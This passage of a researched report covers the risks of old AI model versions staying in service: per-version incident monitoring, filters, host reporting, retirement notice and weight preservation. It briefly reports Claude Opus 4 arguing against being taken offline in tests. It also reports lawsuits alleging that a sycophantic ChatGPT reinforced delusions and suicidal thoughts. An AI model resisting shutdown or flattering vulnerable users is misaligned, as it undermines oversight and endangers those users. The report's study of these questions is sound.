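In those 300 days the old version would cause about 30 harmful events. If it stayed in service for only 143 days, as Claude Haiku 3 did in most Bedrock regions after Anthropic retired it, the supplier would have a 76% chance of seeing at least one. An old version with no recorded incidents may therefore be just as harmful as a new version with ten a day.

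Suppose next that someone publishes a jailbreak that works only on the old version, and its rate of harmful events rises tenfold. If the supplier keeps one rate for the whole service, that rate becomes

(0.999 × 1) + (0.001 × 10) = 1.009 per million

This is a rise of 0.9%, which would take the supplier from 10 detections a day to 10.09. The daily count normally varies by about three in either direction, so the supplier would have to keep counting for more than 13 years before the extra detections exceeded twice the random variation.

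If the supplier keeps a separate rate for the old version, it expects 0.3 detections a month before the jailbreak and 3 a month afterwards. An alarm set to go off at two or more detections in a month would catch the rise within the first month about 80% of the time, and would go off by mistake in about 4% of ordinary months. Suppliers therefore have to count incidents separately for each version, even though the counts for an old version will be small.

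The supplier can divide its counts only so finely. Suppose the old version's traffic all came from 1,000 fine-tuned copies, each with 100 conversations a day. Even if the supplier checked every conversation, it would need about 82 years for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful event on a particular copy. For copies with so little traffic, it has to combine the counts for everything tuned from the same base model and test the individual copies directly.

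### Checking more of the old version's traffic

The improvement that takes the least extra work is to check a larger share of the conversations on old versions. In the example, checking all of them would cut the wait from 300 days to 30. The supplier would have to check 90,000 more conversations a day, which adds only 0.9% to the roughly 10 million it already checks.

Thirty days is the shortest possible wait, because a supplier can only check conversations that have already happened. By then the old version would have caused about three harmful events. If the check missed half of such events, the wait would double.

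False alarms are likely to be the larger problem. If an automated check wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will produce 100 false alarms a day on the old version and find one real case every ten days. Someone would have to read about 1,000 conversations to find each real case, so the supplier would want a second, more careful check before anyone reads them. Some customers also have agreements under which the supplier keeps none of their data, so it can check their conversations only while they are happening.

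Because real harm is so rare, a supplier learns more quickly by testing the old version than by watching real traffic. It can send 10,000 difficult prompts in an afternoon, including newly published jailbreaks and conversations long enough to weaken a toy's safeguards. But it can only test for misuse it has thought of, so it still needs to monitor real traffic.

### Adding new safeguards to an old version

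If a developer trains an old version further to make it safer, customers on a fixed snapshot won't get the improvement unless they switch, and many of them chose a snapshot to avoid such changes. A filter doesn't change the weights, and it protects every user of the deployment as soon as the supplier turns it on.

Filters can often work for more than one model because their input is text. A request for help with a nerve agent looks the same whichever model receives it. Filters that check answers may transfer less well, since an older model may phrase things or format tool calls differently. The supplier can check how well a filter transfers by running it on the old version's traffic for a week or two without letting it block anything. The supplier can then review what the filter would have blocked, and test separately how many harmful answers it would have missed.

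Adapting and testing a filter takes engineers the same amount of time no matter how few customers remain. Under AWS's rules, the developers of many older models on Bedrock may raise prices during the last months of the Legacy period. They could spend some of the extra revenue on the models' safeguards, although AWS does not require them to.

A filter also covers only the service of the supplier that installed it. If Anthropic improves the filters on its own API, Haiku's users on Bedrock don't benefit unless AWS makes a similar change. Developers could make such changes easier by giving hosts the filter with the model and sending them every update. A host might refuse because of the cost or because it prefers its own filter, so the contract would have to specify in advance whether the host must use the developer's.

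Product makers can also add safeguards, with mixed results. FoloToy put Kumma back on sale in November 2025, nine days after its chief executive confirmed the withdrawal, saying it had strengthened its safety modules. In PIRG's 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The improvement may have come from FoloToy's safeguards, a different model, or both. Alilo also promised a thorough review after the 2025 tests, but its bunny failed again a year later.

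In KERO's account of the tests, the bunny and the panda began by treating the user as a child but lost track of this as the conversation went on. This suggests that a separate filter might help. With a fixed instruction that the listener is a small child, it could check each answer the same way however long the conversation had lasted. The maker could add the filter without replacing the model, but would still need a second check on the conversation as a whole, because a series of harmless answers can lead somewhere harmful.

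The connection to tools is a sensible place to monitor models that work as agents. OpenAI introduced its misalignment monitoring with GPT-6 Astra and says it monitors its frontier models in most settings. A customer can also connect GPT-5.1, which OpenAI will serve until April 2027, to a company's email or payment system. If OpenAI monitored only its newest models in this way, a customer using an older model would get different protection from one who gave a newer model the same powers. A rule covering every model with access to such tools would protect both customers, and OpenAI would not have to decide which models still count as frontier.

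### Reports from hosts

When several hosts serve the same old version, each has even less evidence than a single supplier would. Suppose five hosts share the 100,000 daily conversations equally and each checks a tenth of its share. Each would need 1,500 days for a 95% chance of detecting one harmful event, but they would need 300 if they pooled their results. Without pooling, all five could see nothing unusual for years.

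A useful report from a host would give the model version, the number of conversations checked, the number of harmful events found and the filters in use at the time. The developer could add up the counts for all hosts and compare their rates, since a much higher rate on one host could point to a missing filter. The hosts wouldn't have to reveal their total traffic or name their customers.

Hosts would have to agree on what counts as a harmful event, and a host that checks carefully will look worse than one that barely checks. Hosts also have little reason to volunteer reports. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, and none gave any details. Developers can more easily insist on reports, at least for closed models, because they can make reporting a condition of serving the model.

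### Inventories

Companies that use AI models can keep a list of the versions they depend on. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and API key, which helps them find an old version in a forgotten product. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, and Bedrock's can return its lifecycle state.

An inventory has to record where each model runs. On 11 September 2026, a company that checked Bedrock only in Virginia would have found that Claude Haiku 3 had reached its end of life, while its Canadian office could still have been using it. The inventory should also list each model's tools and filters and who is responsible for it, so that staff know whom to call when a new jailbreak appears.

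Suppliers need a similar list of what their customers have built. To a supplier, a chatbot for adults and a toy rabbit for three-year-olds can both look like ordinary API accounts. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's reports, wants AI companies to vet the developers who put their models in toys. A supplier could ask each customer what the product does and whether children will use it, then ask again before moving the customer to a different model. Some customers would lie or forget to reply, and a reseller may not know the answers. Even so, a supplier that had asked would know which accounts to check first when it learned that GPT-4o's safeguards could fail in long conversations.

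Suppliers can't list every running copy of a model whose weights have been downloaded. Download counts don't show how many copies are running, since one person may download a model and never use it, while another copies a single file to a thousand machines. A regulator could require companies in sensitive fields, such as health care, to register the models they run themselves. This would identify a hospital running its own copy of Llama 3, but not someone using the model to commit crimes.

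## Retiring an older version or keeping it

A supplier that knows which old versions it runs can shut some of them down instead of monitoring them. The two main arguments for doing this early are that the supplier will have fewer versions to test and that no user will be left with weaker safeguards.

### Whether early retirement reduces risk

Each extra model in a consumer product adds evaluation and safety monitoring work, as eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. If evaluating a model takes 20 business days for each of the EU Code's four risks, retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could save one OpenAI team 160 business days per round of full evaluations. But OpenAI saves that time only if it would otherwise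 have run the tests. If it had no plans to test the models again, the main benefit of retiring them is that people stop using models whose current risk nobody has measured.

Retirement also takes longer to reduce monitoring work if a model leaves one product at a time. GPT-4o left ChatGPT 11 months before its planned API shutdown, and it needed monitoring throughout those months. Related models also remain in use. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, ChatGPT's voice and image features use a similar base model, and the retirement did not affect them. The speech-to-text model gpt-4o-transcribe will stay in the API until 26 February 2027.

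Whether users get better safeguards depends on which model they move to. OpenAI switched old GPT-4o conversations to newer GPT-5 models. This probably reduced flattery, but Ford and colleagues' results suggest that the same move could make a product less safe if it accepts images.

API customers choose their own replacement for a retired model. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna to GPT-4o users, but a customer could download an open-weight model and run it without any filter. OpenAI would see that customer's traffic stop but wouldn't know where it went. Retirement also doesn't apply to copies on other companies' clouds or on dedicated capacity.

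Early retirement makes the most sense when an old model has a serious weakness that a filter can't fix, and the developer has tested the replacement for that weakness.

### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT twice

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. After protests, it restored the model for paying subscribers. Nairametrics (2026) reported that Altman promised them ample notice of any future retirement.

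On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth, but that newer models now offered more control over personality and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose.

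Fortune (2026) converted the 0.1% into about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. The percentage describes a single day, so it should not be multiplied by ChatGPT's much larger number of weekly users. GPT-4o could have had anywhere from 100,000 users a week, if the same people returned every day, to 700,000, if each came only once. Free users could not choose the model, so its share among people with access was higher than 0.1%. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

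OpenAI may also have treated GPT-4o more strictly than other models before retiring it. According to Nairametrics, one long-time customer complained that harmless questions were flagged on GPT-4o but never on o3 or GPT-4.1. A single complaint can't establish this, but it is consistent with OpenAI having added a filter to one old model.

### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

None of the reasons OpenAI gave in January concerned safety, although people were already suing the company over harm they blamed on GPT-4o. California has brought a group of lawsuits over the model together before one court in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. There are twelve, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' original request, five concern deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old.

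The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. They call ChatGPT's design "sycophantic", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI denies the allegations in the case brought by the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16. It attributes any harm to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

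The coordinated cases are still at an early stage. On 4 August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The parties disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service", and American product liability law traditionally doesn't cover services.

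In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions that led him to kill his mother and himself. On 13 April a judge ruled that a similar suit in the state court was not sufficient reason to dismiss this one, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In these decisions, neither judge ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any harm.

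A newer lawsuit, reported in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), is relevant to the argument for early retirement. Habib died by suicide in April 2026, and his parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death. They say that on 30 March, more than six weeks after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary accounts, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life. LBCI's report does not identify the model, and no court has tested the allegation. But if the family is right, ChatGPT still posed this kind of risk after GPT-4o was removed.

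### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Specialised variants and image models get at least three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance concerns require it.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In 2024 it described 60 days as an exception for the Claude 1 family, which few customers still used. It has given much less notice for its more recent models than it gave for Claude Opus 3.

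| Model and service | Notice given | Retirement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3, API | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5, API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, API | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, API | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |

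Anthropic partly makes up for the short notice by publishing an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. Customers of Claude Opus 4.6 have therefore long known they can rely on it until at least 5 February 2027. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed in October, so Anthropic could now retire it with 60 days' notice.

OpenAI gave three months' notice of retirement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its six-month minimum. Both appear to be generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice on its deprecations page. When it announced the retirement of another group of older models in April, OpenAI cited reliability and easier model selection, but neither reason would justify shorter notice under its exception for safety or compliance.

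Customers need to know whether OpenAI used that exception. If OpenAI found a safety problem in October, customers would be running the affected models for another three months and might want to add their own filters. If OpenAI didn't use the exception, it appears to have missed its own minimum. It could show which applies by writing "safety", "compliance" or "neither" beside each shortened date, without describing a weakness that attackers could use.

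Short notice can also create risk by giving customers less time to test the replacement. Claude Opus 4.5's notice period contains 45 weekdays, including Christmas and New Year, which leaves room for two consecutive 20-day evaluations. GPT-4o's customers have more time, but OpenAI planned to close Evals, its tool for testing models, on 30 November, six weeks before the shutdown. Customers who used Evals have to move their tests elsewhere while choosing a new model. Those with fine-tuned copies face another deadline, because OpenAI's self-service platform stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January.

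### Products that depend on one version

A company may have spent months checking that a particular version makes acceptable decisions in its product. A newer model can be better in general and still decide many individual cases differently.

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examines what happens when a customer replaces a model with the one its host recommends. Siddiqui had asked several models to approve or decline the same 50 cases, three times each. Ku then paired the results to match the replacements recommended by Groq, which hosted all the models.

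| Old model and recommended replacement | Decisions that changed | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → GPT-OSS 120B | 19 of 50 (38%) | 23 → 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → GPT-OSS 20B | 32 of 50 (64%) | 49 → 17 |

Repeating the same case with the same model rarely changed the decision, so ordinary randomness can't explain these differences. But Ku paired the models after the data existed, and some of the changes may have come from different settings. The GPT-OSS models could write longer answers and had a reasoning-effort setting that the Llama runs lacked. With only 50 cases, the 38% also has a confidence interval of roughly 26% to 52%.

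A stricter replacement might be an improvement, since Llama 3.1 8B approved 49 of the 50 cases and so was barely screening anything. But a company that switched automatically would have approved far fewer applicants overnight without deciding to. Customers with validated products therefore have a strong claim to enough notice to repeat their checks, though not to permanent access.

### People attached to a model

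People also become attached to a particular model. Fortune reported that one GPT-4o user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Some users complained that GPT-5.2 felt different, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage this kind of relationship.

VentureBeat describes a critic who saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence that the model had become too good at pleasing people. The protests alone can't show this, since developers also pleaded with OpenAI to keep speech models and fine-tuned copies that nobody accuses of flattery. But the qualities GPT-4o's admirers wanted to keep overlap with those the plaintiffs call dangerous, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that the model is safe for that user.

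Users' attachment to a model is a better argument for a careful transition than for keeping the model indefinitely. Anthropic publishes advice for people losing a model they value, and reminds them that it has deprecated most models about a year after release. Two weeks' notice seems short for someone who talks to a model every day about personal problems. During the notice period, a developer could watch for signs of distress, which it can't do once those users have left.

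### Research and evidence after a model is gone

Researchers need old versions to repeat a study or compare models from different years, as METR did when it revised its time horizons. They can still do this after a version is withdrawn from public use, as long as the developer gives them access to the exact snapshot.

A legal dispute may also require access to the old model. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither rule requires them to keep the model running. In Siddiqui's sample of 22 retired models from three providers, the median model lasted about 16 months, so a dispute could easily begin after the model is gone.

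Saved records can show what a model answered and which instructions it received, but not what it would have answered in different circumstances. In a case like the Raines', a court might want to know whether ChatGPT would have responded differently if its instructions had said that the user was 16. To find out, someone would have to run the original version with and without that instruction.

The tester first has to measure how often the model's answer changes when nothing else does. If the model makes the same decision in all *n* repeated runs, and the runs are independent, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of change is

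3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

After 30 identical decisions, the true rate of different decisions could still be as high as 11%. Bringing that upper limit below 2.4% takes 157 identical decisions. Ku and Siddiqui also want the tester to fix the method in advance and keep every raw answer. If the original model is unavailable, they argue, the tester should say that the question can't be answered, rather than use the successor without disclosing it.

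For GPT-4o, a tester would also have to work out which version to run. OpenAI changed the model several times, including in the update that it rolled back in April 2025, and ChatGPT doesn't tell users which snapshot they are using. Written sources may also have the wrong name for the model. Legal Newsline's quotation from the Soelberg ruling has "GPT-o4", presumably a slip for GPT-4o, although OpenAI also had a model called o4-mini.

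The weights alone would not settle a dispute, because the system prompt and filters also affected the answers. Ku and Siddiqui therefore propose saving the model's identifier, instructions, settings and tools with each important decision. They would also record whether the model is still callable, held in escrow (kept by someone under agreed conditions for later use) or unavailable. Saving all this for every chat would mean keeping a lot of private conversations, so it makes more sense for loan decisions or cases already in dispute.

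### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and keeps the transcript. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi wrote that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI companies, but noted that the public still had no practical way to use most past models.

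Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping the weights of retired models, including safety, research, users who value particular models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. It calls the last reason the most speculative. The safety concern comes from fictional tests in which Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline. When it had no other options, its aversion to shutdown led to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic hopes that models will object less to retirement if it keeps their weights. The tests don't show whether they will, or whether any Claude model has acted this way in real use.

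Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* considers Anthropic's promise to keep model weights a good precedent but doubts that keeping them does much for a model directly. The benefit is clearer for research and disputes. However, the promise doesn't mention system prompts or filters, and it would end if Anthropic went out of business. Anthropic could arrange for an archive to take over the weights if that happened.

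Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available since retiring it on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to approve requests for API access liberally but isn't promising to do the same for every model. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter for its essays. According to The Decoder, critics object that such gestures encourage vulnerable people to believe chatbots are conscious. Anthropic could drop the newsletter and still give researchers the access they need.

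### Public service, restricted access and stored weights

A developer can keep an old version in public service, restrict it to approved users, or store its weights without running it.

| Reason to keep the version | Public service | Restricted access | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' products keep working | Yes | Only for approved customers | No |
| People can use a model they value | Yes | Only if approved | No |
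| Researchers can repeat a study | Yes | Yes, if approved | Only after a restart |
| Experts can rerun a disputed answer | Yes, with the original prompt and filters | Yes, with the original prompt and filters | After a restart, with the original prompt and filters |

An older version that the public can still use needs everything a new one needs, including current filters, tests against new jailbreaks and its own incident count. Claude Opus 3 is retired but largely belongs in this group, because anyone who pays for a subscription can use it.

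If the developer restricts access to an older model, it can ask who wants the model and why, and set an end date for each approval. It should check that approved users aren't reselling access. There will be little traffic to monitor, so the developer still has to test the model directly. It could also save money by running each old model for only two weeks, twice a year, with researchers and auditors submitting their tests in advance.

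Stored weights have no users to monitor, but someone could steal them and run the model without any filters. The developer needs to log every access to the files and compare their hash with one recorded at retirement. It should also restart the model occasionally to check that it still runs properly on newer chips and software. If the model returns to service after two years in storage, the developer needs to test it like a new release, because nobody will have updated its safeguards.
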